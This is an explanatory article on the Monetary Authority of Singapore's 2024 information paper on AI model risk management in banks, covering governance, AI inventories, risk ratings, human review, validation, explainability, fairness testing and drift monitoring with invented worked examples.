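# The Monetary Authority of Singapore's 2024 Information Paper on AI Model Risk Management

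## What is the paper, and what evidence is it based on?

*Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* is an information paper about how banks control the risks of the AI they use. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published it on 5 December 2024. The paper describes good practices that MAS saw at the banks it examined in a mid-2024 thematic review, which is a supervisor's examination of one subject across several institutions.

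Model risk management is the set of policies and checks that limit the harm a model can do when it is wrong or misused. It is older than banks' use of AI. Suppose a bank wants to predict which customers will fail to repay a loan. Its developers train a model on records of past borrowers' income, existing debt and whether they defaulted. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions fit those past outcomes as closely as possible. The model may be wrong, perhaps because the past borrowers were unlike the people now applying. Or it may work well for borrowers like those in the records, but staff may use it on others, for instance in another country. In both cases the bank may lend to people who cannot repay and turn away people who could. To limit this harm, someone who did not build the model tests it, the bank records the purpose for which it approved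 the model, and staff keep comparing the predictions with what borrowers actually do.

MAS defines its terms in an annex. A model is a method, system or approach that turns assumptions and input data into quantitative estimates, decisions or recommended decisions. This includes the economic and statistical models that banks used before AI. Logistic regression, a standard statistical technique, counts as both one of these older models and AI. MAS takes its definition of an AI system from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Such a system is machine-based and infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. One system may contain several models. A use case is the real-world setting in which a bank applies a model or system, such as recommending financial products to customers. Generative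 AI produces text, images, audio or video. MAS contrasts it with conventional AI, which a bank typically trains for one specific task, usually a prediction. Where MAS writes only "AI", it generally means all of these.

Banks already managed the risks of models, but MAS treats AI separately because an AI model may make the results of the system that uses it more uncertain. The paper does not explain why at that point, but its definitions suggest a reason. Programmers write the rules of an ordinary payment system, so they can work out what it will do with a given input. A machine learning model derives its rules from data, so its output for a new customer is an estimate, which can be wrong when that customer differs from earlier ones or when customers' habits change.

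### What the banks used AI for

MAS singles out XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost in its account of the banks' AI. Each of these models consists of many decision trees, which are branching series of questions about the data, such as whether a transfer is above a certain sum or whether the recipient is new. Training builds the trees one after another, each to correct the errors of the one before, a technique known as boosting. The model then combines the outputs of all the trees to make a prediction. MAS describes these models as explainable because developers can measure how much each feature of the data contributes to the predictions.

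Banks used such models to spot abnormal movements in financial markets and to estimate loan prepayment rates (how fast borrowers pay off loans ahead of schedule). The same kind of model was common in systems that detect money laundering and fraud. Banks also used AI to predict customers' preferences, personalise product recommendations and help manage feedback. Internally, they used it to check customer information, rank IT incidents by urgency and forecast how much cash people would withdraw from cash machines. Financial firms also used older language and image tools to gauge the sentiment of news reports or digitise paper documents. Their use of generative AI was still at an early stage, mostly to assist staff.

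MAS names four kinds of risk from these uses and gives a hypothetical example of each, without citing any incident, bank or sum of money. Inaccurate AI in risk management could lead a bank to misjudge its risks and lose money (financial risk). AI that automates financial operations could behave unexpectedly and disrupt a critical process or introduce errors into it (operational risk). AI that performs poorly at detecting money laundering could cause the bank to break anti-money-laundering regulations (regulatory risk). A chatbot that gives customers wrong or inappropriate information could bring complaints and bad press (reputational risk).

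### Legal standing and scope

MAS had been working on the responsible use of AI for six years before the December 2024 paper. In 2018 it drew up the FEAT principles (fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency) with the industry. One of them, reprinted in the ITU's *Big data, machine learning, consumer protection and privacy*, is that decisions driven by AI or data analytics should not systematically disadvantage individuals or groups unless the firm can justify those decisions. The principle left banks to work out how to check for this, and in November 2019 MAS started the Veritas Initiative with an industry consortium to supply the methods. The consortium, by then 27 firms and organisations, released five white papers and an open-source toolkit, according to Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority of Singapore-led industry consortium publishes assessment methodologies* (2022). Project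 MindForge, an offshoot of Veritas, took up generative AI, and its first phase ended in November 2023 with a risk framework. In July 2024 MAS published a paper on the cyber risks of generative AI, from deepfakes and phishing to the manipulation of a firm's own models. These earlier publications dealt mainly with principles, methods and threats, while the December paper reports on what banks were already doing.

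The information paper creates no legal duty. According to a classification of MAS instruments reproduced on the compliance website AML-CFT, notices are binding on the institutions they address, while guidelines are not. Ignoring guidelines is not an offence and brings no civil penalty, although how well an institution observes them may affect MAS's overall assessment of its risk. Baker McKenzie's *What are the main sources of regulatory laws in your jurisdiction?* gives the same account of guidelines. Under the AML-CFT classification, circulars have no legal effect. The classification does not include information papers, and this one sets no penalties, deadlines or duties to report to MAS.

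MAS nevertheless writes that the good practices "should generally apply to other financial institutions", which "should take reference from these" when they develop and deploy AI. A bank's risk officer will take "should" from a supervisor seriously. Information papers can carry considerable weight. For example, MAS expects firms to benchmark their policies against the practices in a later one, on market conduct in the financial advisory industry, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Information Paper Outlines Supervisory Expectations and Good Practices*. The comparison is limited because that paper drew on existing guidelines about fair dealing. In December 2024 MAS was still "considering supervisory guidance" on AI for all institutions. That guidance became the Guidelines of 7 October 2026, which take effect a year later, according to Tan (2026) in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines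 for Singapore's financial sector*.

The paper covers only the parts of model risk management that are more relevant to AI, and it sets no binding requirements. It leaves out general data governance, technology and cyber risk, and the general management of outside suppliers. Existing notices and guidelines on those subjects continue to apply, so a bank that follows every practice in the paper could still break a rule on outsourcing.

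Some commentators have described the paper's contents as recommendations. K&L Gates' *Managing Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a law firm's alert, does so in its title and throughout, as does Werner (2024) in *AI Risk Management in Financial Institutions Gains Focus in Latest MAS Report*. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted MAS artificial intelligence model risk management observations for financial institutions* goes further and classifies the paper under "design requirements". MAS itself uses "recommendation" only for what models produce, such as suggested products, and in the title of another agency's guidelines. Most of the paper's sentences report what MAS observed. On generative AI, for example, MAS wrote that banks "generally try to apply" their existing governance structures. K&L Gates presents this as something "MAS suggests" banks and other institutions should do.

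The label still has some basis. MAS chose which practices to report, called them good and told other institutions to refer to them, and in places it says in its own voice what firms "need to" do. Rahmat Lim's *MAS publishes information paper on AI model risk management* (2024) puts it more accurately by saying that MAS "encourages" institutions to refer to the practices. Stronger wording obscures the difference between a control that MAS thinks every bank should have and one that it happened to see at some banks in 2024.

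The claim that the review exposed weaknesses is much less well supported. According to AI CERTs, a certification vendor, the review "highlighted model-risk weaknesses", but its article, *Finance Regulation Shifts With Singapore AI Risk Rules*, carries a disclaimer that AI may have generated some of the content. The MAS paper contains no list of deficiencies and no criticism of any identifiable bank, though MAS may have found serious failings that it did not publish. The closest the paper comes is a footnote about a small number of banks that kept their central records of AI in spreadsheets, which MAS considered more prone to problems such as outdated entries. Readers can infer other gaps, since a practice found at "most banks" was presumably missing at the rest, and a reference to "more advanced banks" implies less advanced ones. But the difficulties MAS discusses at length mainly concern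 the technology and suppliers who disclose too little about it.

### The evidence

MAS says it reviewed selected banks to gather good practices and share them across the industry, because the maturity of AI risk management may vary a great deal between institutions. It does not say how many banks it selected, which ones, or by what criteria. Werner calls them "leading banks", which is not MAS's phrase. In a later release, which appears as Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025), MAS called them "key banks". That phrase suggests, but does not establish, that they were large or systemically important institutions with more money and specialists than most.

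The paper's method is also hard to reconstruct. MAS refers to "information gathered during the review" without saying whether its staff sent questionnaires, interviewed managers, read internal documents or tested any models. Phrases such as "some banks shared that" and "banks felt that" show that at least some of the material is the banks' own account of themselves. Many other observations describe what a bank's standards and processes require of developers. These requirements are evidence of what the bank intends, but the paper has no figures on how faithfully staff follow them.

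The paper also gives no figures for how common any practice is. MAS instead uses the terms "all banks", "most", "some", "a few", "one bank", and occasionally "a number of banks" or just "banks", without defining them. "Most banks" should mean more than half of those in the review, and probably fewer than all, because MAS writes "all banks" elsewhere. It also means that the practice is feasible, since several banks have adopted it.

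The paper's phrase "most banks" gives only a rough idea of how many banks follow a practice. If the review covered five banks, a number chosen purely for illustration, "most" would mean three or four; if it covered twenty, it could mean anything from eleven to nineteen. The phrase does not give the share of all banks in Singapore, because nothing indicates that the sample was representative. It also may not refer to the same banks each time, so the paper's statements about "most banks", taken together, may describe a more thorough bank than any in the review. Of five banks, for example, the first three might follow one practice, the last three a second, and the first, second and fourth a third. Most banks would then follow each practice, but no bank would follow all three.

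These words can easily change when the paper is summarised. Clifford Chance's *Good Practices for AI Model Risk Management for Singapore Financial Institutions* (2025) is mostly a close summary, but it says "some banks" use their central records to follow AI through its life cycle where MAS wrote "a few", and "most banks" match their tests to a model's purpose where MAS wrote only of banks in general. MAS's original wording is therefore a safer source for how widespread a control is.

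The larger gap in the evidence is that MAS does not show whether the practices worked. It reports no model failures or losses, no error rates from before and after a bank introduced a control, and no comparison between banks that had a control and banks that lacked it. The label "good practice" therefore rests on the judgement of MAS's supervisors. Their judgement has some value because they see inside many institutions and outsiders do not, but a reader cannot check it. The review's design also favours positive findings, since staff who set out to collect good practices will have had little reason to write up a control that a bank tried and found useless.

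MAS has a fair defence against much of this criticism, because it wanted to share the banks' practices and never claimed to measure them. The counts hardly matter for that purpose, since a bank that wonders whether a control is workable can learn a good deal from one example. Anonymity may also have made the banks more willing to talk, though MAS does not give this as a reason.

The defence is weaker when the practices are applied beyond the reviewed banks. MAS extended them to other financial institutions in the paper itself, and said in the 2025 release carried by Mondo Visione that its proposed Guidelines for the whole sector built on the review and on discussions with institutions. But the review covered no insurers or fund managers, and the paper has no evidence on what these controls would cost a small firm with one purchased AI tool, or whether they would help it.

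## How did the banks oversee AI, keep track of it and rate its risks?

MAS found that the banks it reviewed already had functions for managing the risks of models, data, technology, outside suppliers and legal compliance, and that these kept their key roles in overseeing AI. But one AI system can concern all of these functions at once. Suppose a bank has a chatbot that answers staff questions from its internal documents. The data team checks who may see the documents, the security team looks for leaks, and the lawyers read the supplier's contract. Each team can do its job properly while nobody checks whether the answers are right often enough for staff to rely on them, because each assumes another team is doing so.

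"A number of banks" had set up cross-functional forums to avoid such gaps. Members typically came from data and analytics, risk management, legal and compliance, technology, audit, and the business units concerned. The forum set a common framework for AI risk across the bank and revised the bank's requirements as its use of AI grew. It also evaluated the use cases that needed the views of several functions, so routine ones presumably went ahead without it. MAS does not say whether a forum could veto a project. Audit's membership is a little awkward, since internal auditors normally examine decisions they took no part in. Having auditors attend without voting would avoid most of that problem, but MAS does not describe how the banks arranged it.

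Some banks also compiled their AI-related policies into one central guide so that developers in different departments worked to the same standards. Most banks had reviewed their existing policies and updated them where necessary. Updates were needed, for example, for models that keep learning from new data after launch. A bank usually tests and approves a model, then uses that version. If the model changes every week, the version in use soon differs from the approved one, so the bank needs a rule for how much change should trigger a new test.

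Most banks had published internal principles on matters such as fairness and transparency. To turn these into specific tasks, some banks mapped each principle to key controls, and each control to the function responsible for it. MAS gives no example, but in a hypothetical case, a bank might turn "we use AI fairly" into a comparison of loan approval rates between men and women before launch, and make the credit risk team responsible for doing it.

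The banks had plans to train staff and senior executives, and developed courses on using AI effectively and responsibly. Some had set up an AI centre of excellence, a specialist team that promotes new uses and good practice across the bank.

### Deciding what counts as AI

A bank can apply its AI controls only to the AI it knows about, and MAS acknowledges that "considerable ambiguity remains" about what counts as AI, even under widely accepted definitions. Logistic regression, for example, counts as both a statistical method and AI. To predict whether a borrower will default, it multiplies each of the borrower's characteristics by a weight learned from past loans, adds the results, and converts the total *z* into a probability of default, *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)). In an invented example, *z* = −3 + 4 × the ratio of debt to income. A borrower with a ratio of 0.25 has a *z* of −2 and a default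 probability of about 12%. At a ratio of 0.5, *z* is −1 and the probability is about 27%.

A bank that counts every logistic regression as AI may have to put old credit scorecards through new AI procedures. If it counts none as AI, two models that do the same job and make similar errors may face different rules because one team classified its model as statistics.

Most banks started from the definition of a model in their existing policies and extended it to cover features specific to AI. This could include a step-by-step guide to the techniques that met the bank's definition. Some banks told MAS that they looked for uncertainty in the output, which they regarded as a source of risk common to AI and conventional models. That test is useful for deciding whether a tool needs controls, but it cannot distinguish AI from conventional models.

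Banks typically kept AI models in their regular model inventories and tagged them as AI. A borderline case such as a logistic regression would still go through the ordinary model checks without the tag, so whether it counts as AI may matter less than it seems to. A tool that nobody thinks of as a model, such as a summarising feature in office software, could receive neither the ordinary checks nor those for AI.

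The function in charge of model risk usually ran the process for identifying AI. It might set up attestations, in which staff formally declared what AI they used, and make the final decision when people disagreed about whether something was AI. Some banks also built online portals so that staff classified tools consistently. An attestation makes a named person answerable for the declaration, but a manager who does not recognise a tool as AI can sign a wrong declaration in good faith, and the model risk function can correct it only if somebody raises a doubt.

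### What the inventory records

After identifying its AI, a bank records it in a central AI inventory, which lists where the bank uses AI, for what approved purpose, and who is responsible. MAS stresses the approved scope, meaning the purpose, country, system and other conditions for which the bank developed and validated the AI. Approval in one country should not automatically count as approval in another, because the data and assumptions may differ and the AI may perform worse there.

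The table shows an entry for an invented fraud detection model. The fields follow those that MAS found across the banks, but all the values are made up.

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Estimate the probability that a card payment is fraudulent |
| Scope of use | Personal cards; automatic block above a probability of 90% |
| Jurisdiction | Singapore only |
| Model type | Boosted decision trees |
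| Output | A probability between 0 and 1 |
| Upstream dependencies | Card transaction feed; a separate model that scores the customer's device |
| Downstream dependencies | Payment system; fraud team's case list |
| Status | In use |
| Risk materiality | High |
| Approvals | Validation in January; deployment in February |
| Responsible AI requirements | Quarterly comparison of wrongful blocks by age group |
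| Waivers | Permission to train on 9 months of data instead of 12, until June |
| Personal information | Customer's name and mobile number |
| People responsible | Owner, sponsor, developers, users and validators, each by name |

Suppose the bank's Malaysian branch asks to use the model. The entry limits it to Singapore, so the branch would first need its own validation and approval. Customers in Malaysia may shop at different times or pay in different ways, so a pattern that suggests fraud in one country may be ordinary in the other. If another team is changing the model that scores devices, the owner of the fraud model can see from the upstream field that the fraud model's inputs are about to change and that it needs retesting.

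Most banks kept the inventory in dedicated software, which could track approvals and unresolved issues automatically and identify AI systems that depended on one another. Such software can, for example, send a reminder before a waiver expires. The few banks that still used spreadsheets lacked these features and had to rely on staff to notice. A few banks also built checkpoints into the inventory for each stage of a model's life, or used it to monitor risks that build up across several systems.

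One bank built a separate inventory of AI use cases that linked its model inventory to other records of its data, technology and operational controls. The model inventory alone might show that the bank has a fraud model. The linked records could also show staff which database supplies its data and which controls protect that database, which would save time if the database failed. MAS says the bank gained a clear view of these links, but does not report what the work cost or how the bank kept the sources consistent.

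### Rating the risk

Banks used the risk materiality rating, one of the fields in the table, to decide how deeply to validate and monitor each AI system. To set the rating, most banks considered both numbers and qualitative judgements, which MAS groups under impact, complexity and reliance. Impact is the financial, operational, regulatory or reputational harm that the AI could do to the bank, its customers or others. Complexity depends on the nature of the model or system and how new the area of use is. Reliance depends on how much autonomy the AI has and whether people are "in the loop", meaning that a person reviews or decides before an output takes effect.

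The fraud model would probably rate high on impact, since a wrongful block can leave a customer unable to pay for a hotel and a missed fraud costs money. Its complexity is moderate because boosted trees are harder to follow than a logistic regression, but banks have used them widely for fraud. Reliance is high because the model blocks payments without waiting for a person to approve.

A hypothetical tool that summarises internal documents for staff would have nearly the opposite profile. Its impact is low if staff use it to decide which reports to read, and reliance is low if they open the original before acting. Complexity is high because the tool uses a large language model, whose errors are hard to predict or explain.

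The paper gives no weights, formula or cut-offs for combining these judgements into one rating, so two banks could follow its practices and rate the same tool differently. Suppose both score each dimension from 1 (low) to 3 (high). The fraud model scores 3, 2 and 3, an average of 2.7, and the summariser scores 1, 3 and 1, an average of 1.7. A bank that uses the average would treat the fraud model more strictly, but one that uses the highest score would give both tools a 3 and might put as much effort into validating the summariser as the fraud model, which can stop customers' payments.

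A few banks wrote detailed definitions of impact for each business function, which should at least make ratings more consistent within a bank. Most banks also checked over time that ratings were still appropriate, and reviewed the measures behind them. For instance, if staff began pasting the summaries into loan applications, the tool's impact and reliance would both rise, even if nobody changed the model.

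### Human review as a safeguard

Human review can lower a model's risk rating. If the bank changes the fraud model so that an analyst must confirm each block, reliance on the model falls. The overall rating may then fall too, and the model may receive lighter validation and monitoring. This is sensible if the analyst catches the model's mistakes. But if the model proposes 100 wrong blocks and the analyst stops only 20, 80 customers still suffer, and the bank has also relaxed its other checks.

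Good evidence shows that people can fail at this task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias as a tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust. When later suggestions were wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. A fraud analyst who has confirmed hundreds of correct blocks may be in a similar position, although real fraud systems will have different error rates.

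Training, one of the measures that the banks adopted, may not be enough to stop people from relying on wrong AI output. In a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases each. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult suggestions from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and about 70% in both groups did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Doctors given access to unaltered suggestions scored 84.9% on average, against 73.3% for those whose suggestions contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the effect of the errors, but it did not eliminate it.

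Reviewers can also go wrong by rejecting good advice. The closest evidence to banking comes from *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), an experiment in which 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany chose between pairs of applicants for loans or jobs. Some worked alone, some saw recommendations from an AI built for accuracy, and some saw recommendations from one built to ignore gender and nationality. Participants followed even the strongest recommendations only 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random. Bankers who saw the accuracy-focused AI's advice chose borrowers who repaid an average of 109.8 points on a 100-point loan, compared with 109.1 for bankers without AI. They would have received 119.8 if they had always followed the advice.

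The bankers' review removed nearly all the AI's benefit without reliably removing its faults. The accuracy-focused AI favoured German applicants, and its advice shifted participants' choices against Italians. Participants followed its advice about as often as the fairer AI's. Those who said they had relied on the AI did not follow its advice more often, so a bank cannot learn much about its reviewers' reliance on AI by asking them. However, the task was artificial. The applicants' results came from laboratory games, and some participants found the setting unfamiliar.

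Other findings are more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers four studies that found no automation bias, all of which tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. Several studies that did find it used online workers with no stake in the answer. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), US military cadets followed incorrect AI advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the general public. Both groups answered before seeing the AI's answer, which may partly explain the low figures.

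AI can also improve human review. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether debt claims met the legal requirements for a court to rule against someone who had not responded. An AI assistant raised their accuracy by 6.0% and cut their time by over 25%. This is a good reason to give reviewers AI tools, but it does not settle how to rate the AI's risk, because a team can become more accurate overall and still miss many of the AI's own mistakes. A bank that relies on the analyst to stop wrongful blocks needs to know how many the analyst misses.

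The design of the review seems to matter a good deal. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 online participants check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Participants who had to supply the right figure whenever they flagged an error accepted more wrong suggestions. Bonuses for good performance had no consistent effect. People sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably. A bank that makes analysts write a justification only when they overrule the fraud model may therefore discourage them from doing so. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists remedies that include requiring a written reason for agreement as well as disagreement, having reviewers make their own judgement before they see the AI's, keeping workloads manageable, and auditing a sample of cases where reviewers agreed with the AI.

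Banks could deal with much of this by using the periodic review of ratings that MAS describes to check the reviewers as well as the model. A bank could slip known errors into the analysts' queue, count how many they catch and how many correct blocks they overturn, and lower the reliance rating only if the results justify it. In describing the ratings, MAS does not say whether any bank tested its reviewers this way before treating them as a safeguard. MAS's later Guidelines say human oversight should account for automation bias and decision fatigue, according to Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management in Financial Institutions in Singapore*.

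## How did the banks test AI before use and monitor it afterwards?

MAS found that most banks had baseline standards for developing, validating and monitoring all AI, and added stricter rules for the uses they had rated as riskier. The invented card fraud model from the inventory table has a high rating, so both the standards and the stricter rules would apply to it.

### Data and the choice of model

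Most banks wanted training and test data to represent the conditions in which they would use the AI, including stressed ones. The fraud model has a waiver to train on nine months of past card payments instead of twelve. If the missing months include the year-end shopping season, it may flag ordinary December purchases as suspicious. Each payment is labelled fraudulent or genuine, and these labels can also be wrong. If a customer doesn't notice a fraud, the payment is labelled genuine, and the model learns to let similar ones through. Banks therefore checked the labelling and other processing steps for errors and bias, and recorded where the data came from so that staff could trace a problem to its source.

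Most banks required developers to justify choosing a complex AI model over a simpler one. Some also made them build a challenger, a simpler model used to measure how much the complex one improves performance. If a logistic regression catches 72 of 100 frauds and boosted trees catch 80 with the same number of false alarms, the bank can decide whether catching eight more frauds justifies using a model that is harder to explain. The comparison is fair only if the developers try hard to make the challenger perform well, and a team that wants to use boosted trees has little reason to do so. A validator can check their effort by trying to improve the challenger.

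### Testing

A complex model can fit its training data too closely, which is known as overfitting. Suppose one past fraud was a purchase of $312.40 at a shoe shop at 3:12 a.m. With enough branches, the trees can memorise that exact combination, which doesn't help detect later fraud. The model then performs extremely well on its training data but badly on new payments.

Banks reduced this risk by limiting the number and depth of the trees, and by asking developers to justify features that added little or made no business sense. They also tested models on unseen data. In K-fold cross-validation, developers split the data into K parts and train the model K times, each time holding back a different part for testing. An out-of-time test uses data from a later period, for instance training on data from January to June and testing on data from July to September. The out-of-time test is probably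 better for fraud, because a random split can put payments by the same criminals in both the training and the test data.

MAS lists several other tests that banks may run, without saying how many banks ran each:

- Sensitivity analysis changes the inputs to see how the output responds. If one extra dollar moves the probability of fraud from 20% to 95%, the developers need to find out why.
- Stability analysis compares data and predictions from different periods, and checks whether any differences affect performance.
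- Sub-population analysis measures performance for separate groups. A model that catches 80 of 100 frauds might catch 76 of 90 among established customers but only 4 of 10 among new ones.
- Error analysis looks for patterns in the mistakes, such as false alarms that cluster among people travelling abroad.
- Stress testing uses extreme inputs, such as a hundred payments from one card in a minute.

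Some banks also ran adversarial tests, in which testers try to make the model fail.

The banks tried to choose performance measures that suited each model's purpose. Suppose the fraud model scores 10,000 payments, of which 100 are fraudulent, and flags any that score above a cut-off for the fraud team. The table compares two cut-offs. Recall is the share of fraudulent payments that the model flags, and precision is the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent.

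| | Higher cut-off | Lower cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught | 80 | 95 |
| False alarms | 200 | 900 |
| Recall | 80% | 95% |
| Precision | 28.6% | 9.5% |
| All payments classified correctly | 97.8% | 91.0% |

The last row is a poor guide, since a model that flagged nothing would classify 99% of payments correctly but catch no fraud. The lower cut-off catches 15 more frauds but adds 700 false alarms, or about 47 for each extra fraud. If a missed fraud costs the bank $500 and a false alarm costs $5, the change saves $7,500 and costs $3,500. If a false alarm costs $15 instead, the change costs $10,500, more than it saves, and the bank should keep the higher cut-off.

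Most banks set thresholds for acceptable performance, and MAS says developers and validators need to agree on them. It makes sense to agree before anyone sees the results, since otherwise the developers can argue for whatever threshold their model meets.

### Explaining the output

All the banks had added explainability to their development standards. A global explanation identifies the features that matter most to a model overall, and a local explanation identifies those that led to a particular output. In MAS's fraud example, high transaction values may be the most important sign of fraud overall, while the model may flag one small payment because it involves an unfamiliar location.

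Two common methods are SHAP and LIME. SHAP takes the difference between a model's output for one case and its average output, and divides it among the features. Suppose the average fraud score is 2%, and a payment with an unusual amount and an unusual country scores 60%. The score would be 10% if only the amount were known, and 30% if only the country were known. If SHAP adds the amount first, the amount contributes 8 points and the country 50. If it adds the country first, the country contributes 28 points and the amount 30. SHAP averages over both orders, giving 19 points to the amount and 39 to the country, which add up to the 58-point difference. Averaging such results over many payments gives a global explanation.

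LIME makes slightly altered copies of the payment, runs the fraud model on them, and fits a simple model to the results. The simple model's weights are the explanation, which is valid only for payments similar to the original.

Some banks set a minimum level of explainability for each type of use, probably strictest for credit decisions. Others required developers to explore ways to explain all AI, but left the owners and users to decide how much explainability was enough and to justify their decision. Developers also had to check whether the important features made sense to the business. This can expose a model that relies on a coincidence in the data, though it may also cast doubt on a real pattern that nobody expected.

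A serious criticism of these methods is that the explanation can change when the bank retrains the model, even on the same data. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, give the example of a credit model that uses income and debt-to-income ratio, which are strongly correlated. The model can predict about equally well by relying more on either one, and the random numbers used in training can determine which. Over 20 retrainings, SHAP may rank income first about half the time. They proved that when features are correlated in this way, no ranking can at once reflect the individual model, stay the same after retraining, and put every feature in order. They found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed.

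*SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025), a study of credit card defaults in Taiwan, found that SHAP's importance rankings were stable for the strongest and weakest features but varied widely for others. A bank can therefore be fairly confident about a dominant feature, but should be careful about telling a customer which of two similarly important features mattered more.

Caraker and colleagues suggest averaging SHAP values over at least 25 models. This brings reversals below 1%, but equally important features come out tied. The average may also fail to describe the one model that blocked a customer's payment. In *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) accept that explanations can be unstable, inaccurate or misleading, but argue that banks can use several methods together. They suggest that regulators could allow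 a complex model if it performs clearly better, falls only slightly short on explainability, and has extra safeguards such as frequent stability tests and human oversight.

That reply depends partly on explanations being useful to the people overseeing the model. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, tested this with 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, who made 3,735 case reviews. The experiment compared explanations from eight versions of the method behind SHAP with no explanation. None of the versions made decisions more accurate, but explanations made participants more confident. Several of the researchers work at Feedzai, which sells fraud detection software, so the result hardly favours their employer. Explanations may still help developers find faults before launch, which the experiment did not test. But a bank should not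 assume that showing them to analysts makes human review a better safeguard.

### Fairness

Most banks formally assessed fairness when a use of AI could significantly affect individuals. The assessment generally had four steps:

1. List the protected features, such as gender, race and age.
2. Check whether the model's training used any of them, and identify the groups at risk. The check could include proxies, which are features closely correlated with a protected one.
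3. Where necessary, measure how far the model's decisions disadvantage those groups.
4. Where necessary, justify using the protected features.

Suppose the fraud model uses age, and blocks 1% of genuine payments by customers under 65 but 3% of those by older customers. The developers could train a second version without age. If that version catches 79 frauds instead of 80 and the gap between the groups shrinks, the case for keeping age is weak. If it catches only 60, the bank has a harder decision, because older customers may also be frequent victims of fraud.

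The second step is the weak point, because developers who overlook a proxy may conclude that no group is at risk and never take the measurement. MAS says explainability methods can help find sensitive features, but Caraker and colleagues show that SHAP, one such method, is unreliable for detecting proxies when features are correlated, since the result can depend on the random numbers used in training. Directly comparing wrongful blocks across groups avoids this problem. The invented inventory entry requires this comparison by age group every quarter, whatever features the model uses.

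### Independent validation and peer review

Before deployment, a validator reviews how the developers built the model and checks that it performs as intended. To make this possible, most banks expanded their documentation requirements for AI. Typical records included the data, the code, the settings and the random seed, a number that fixes the random choices made in training. A validator can use these records to rebuild the same model. Training it with other seeds would also be useful, to see how much its results depend on chance.

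One bank required independent validation of all AI, with more depth for riskier uses. Most of the others required it only for higher-risk AI and used peer review for the rest. Peer reviewers were usually developers from another team in the same unit or reporting line.

The main argument for peer review is that it saves independent validators' time. Suppose a bank has 200 AI models, 30 of them high-risk, and each independent validation takes 15 working days. Validating every model would take 3,000 days, or nearly 14 people working full-time for a year. Validating only the high-risk models would take 450 days, or about two people. Peers may also know the data better than a central team, but they may share the developers' assumptions and may hesitate to delay a project that their own manager wants to launch.

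Peer review for lower-risk AI seems a reasonable compromise, provided the risk ratings are right. A model whose risk is rated too low gets both a less independent review and lighter monitoring. A bank could guard against this by having independent validators recheck a random sample of the peer-reviewed models.

On validators' independence, the paper cites SR 11-7, US guidance from 2011 under which validators should generally have no responsibility for a model's development or use, and no stake in whether it passes. The Federal Reserve and two other US agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026 with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. Under the new guidance, the quality of validation depends on how rigorous and effective the review is, not on how the bank organises its risk management. It still calls for challenge by experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough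 influence to bring about changes. This leaves more room for demanding peer review, but not for peer review in which the reviewers cannot stop a launch. The Federal Reserve also states that failure to follow the guidance, which excludes generative AI, will not lead to supervisory criticism.

### Launch and monitoring

A model can pass validation and still fail when the bank connects it to live systems, for example because the payment feed records amounts in cents and the training data used dollars. Banks applied their usual software checks, and some added forward testing for selected high-risk uses, which means running the AI on limited live data or with a limited group of users. A fraud model might score 5% of payments for a month without blocking any, while staff compare its scores with the frauds that customers later report. Some banks also confirmed before launch that human oversight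 and backup models were in place, and that users had been trained in the AI's limitations.

All the banks monitored their AI after launch, generally with the same measures they had used in testing. Some set tiered thresholds. For a fraud model with 80% recall at launch, a fall to 76% might trigger an early warning, a fall to 72% retraining, and a fall to 65% a complete redevelopment. Most banks also had a process to track breaches until staff resolved them and to escalate the more serious ones.

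Recall is slow to measure because the bank often learns of a fraud only when a customer notices it. The wait is longer for loans. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes a credit model that predicts defaults over 12 months, so the bank must wait a year to check its predictions. In the meantime, a bank can look for drift, meaning changes in the data or in the relationships the model learned.

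### Measuring drift

A common measure is the Population Stability Index (PSI), which compares how a set of values was distributed when developers built the model with how it is distributed now. The bank divides the values into bands and calculates

PSI = Σ (actual − expected) × ln(actual / expected),

where "expected" is a band's original share, "actual" is its current share, and Σ means the sum over all bands. Suppose 50% of payments originally had low fraud scores, 30% medium and 20% high, and the shares are now 40%, 30% and 30%. The low band contributes (0.4 − 0.5) × ln(0.4/0.5), or about 0.022. The medium band contributes nothing, and the high band contributes (0.3 − 0.2) × ln(0.3/0.2), or about 0.041. The PSI is therefore about 0.063.

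Under a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and anything higher a substantial one. The bank would probably not act on a PSI of 0.063, even though the share of payments with high scores has risen by half and the fraud team may have far more cases to review.

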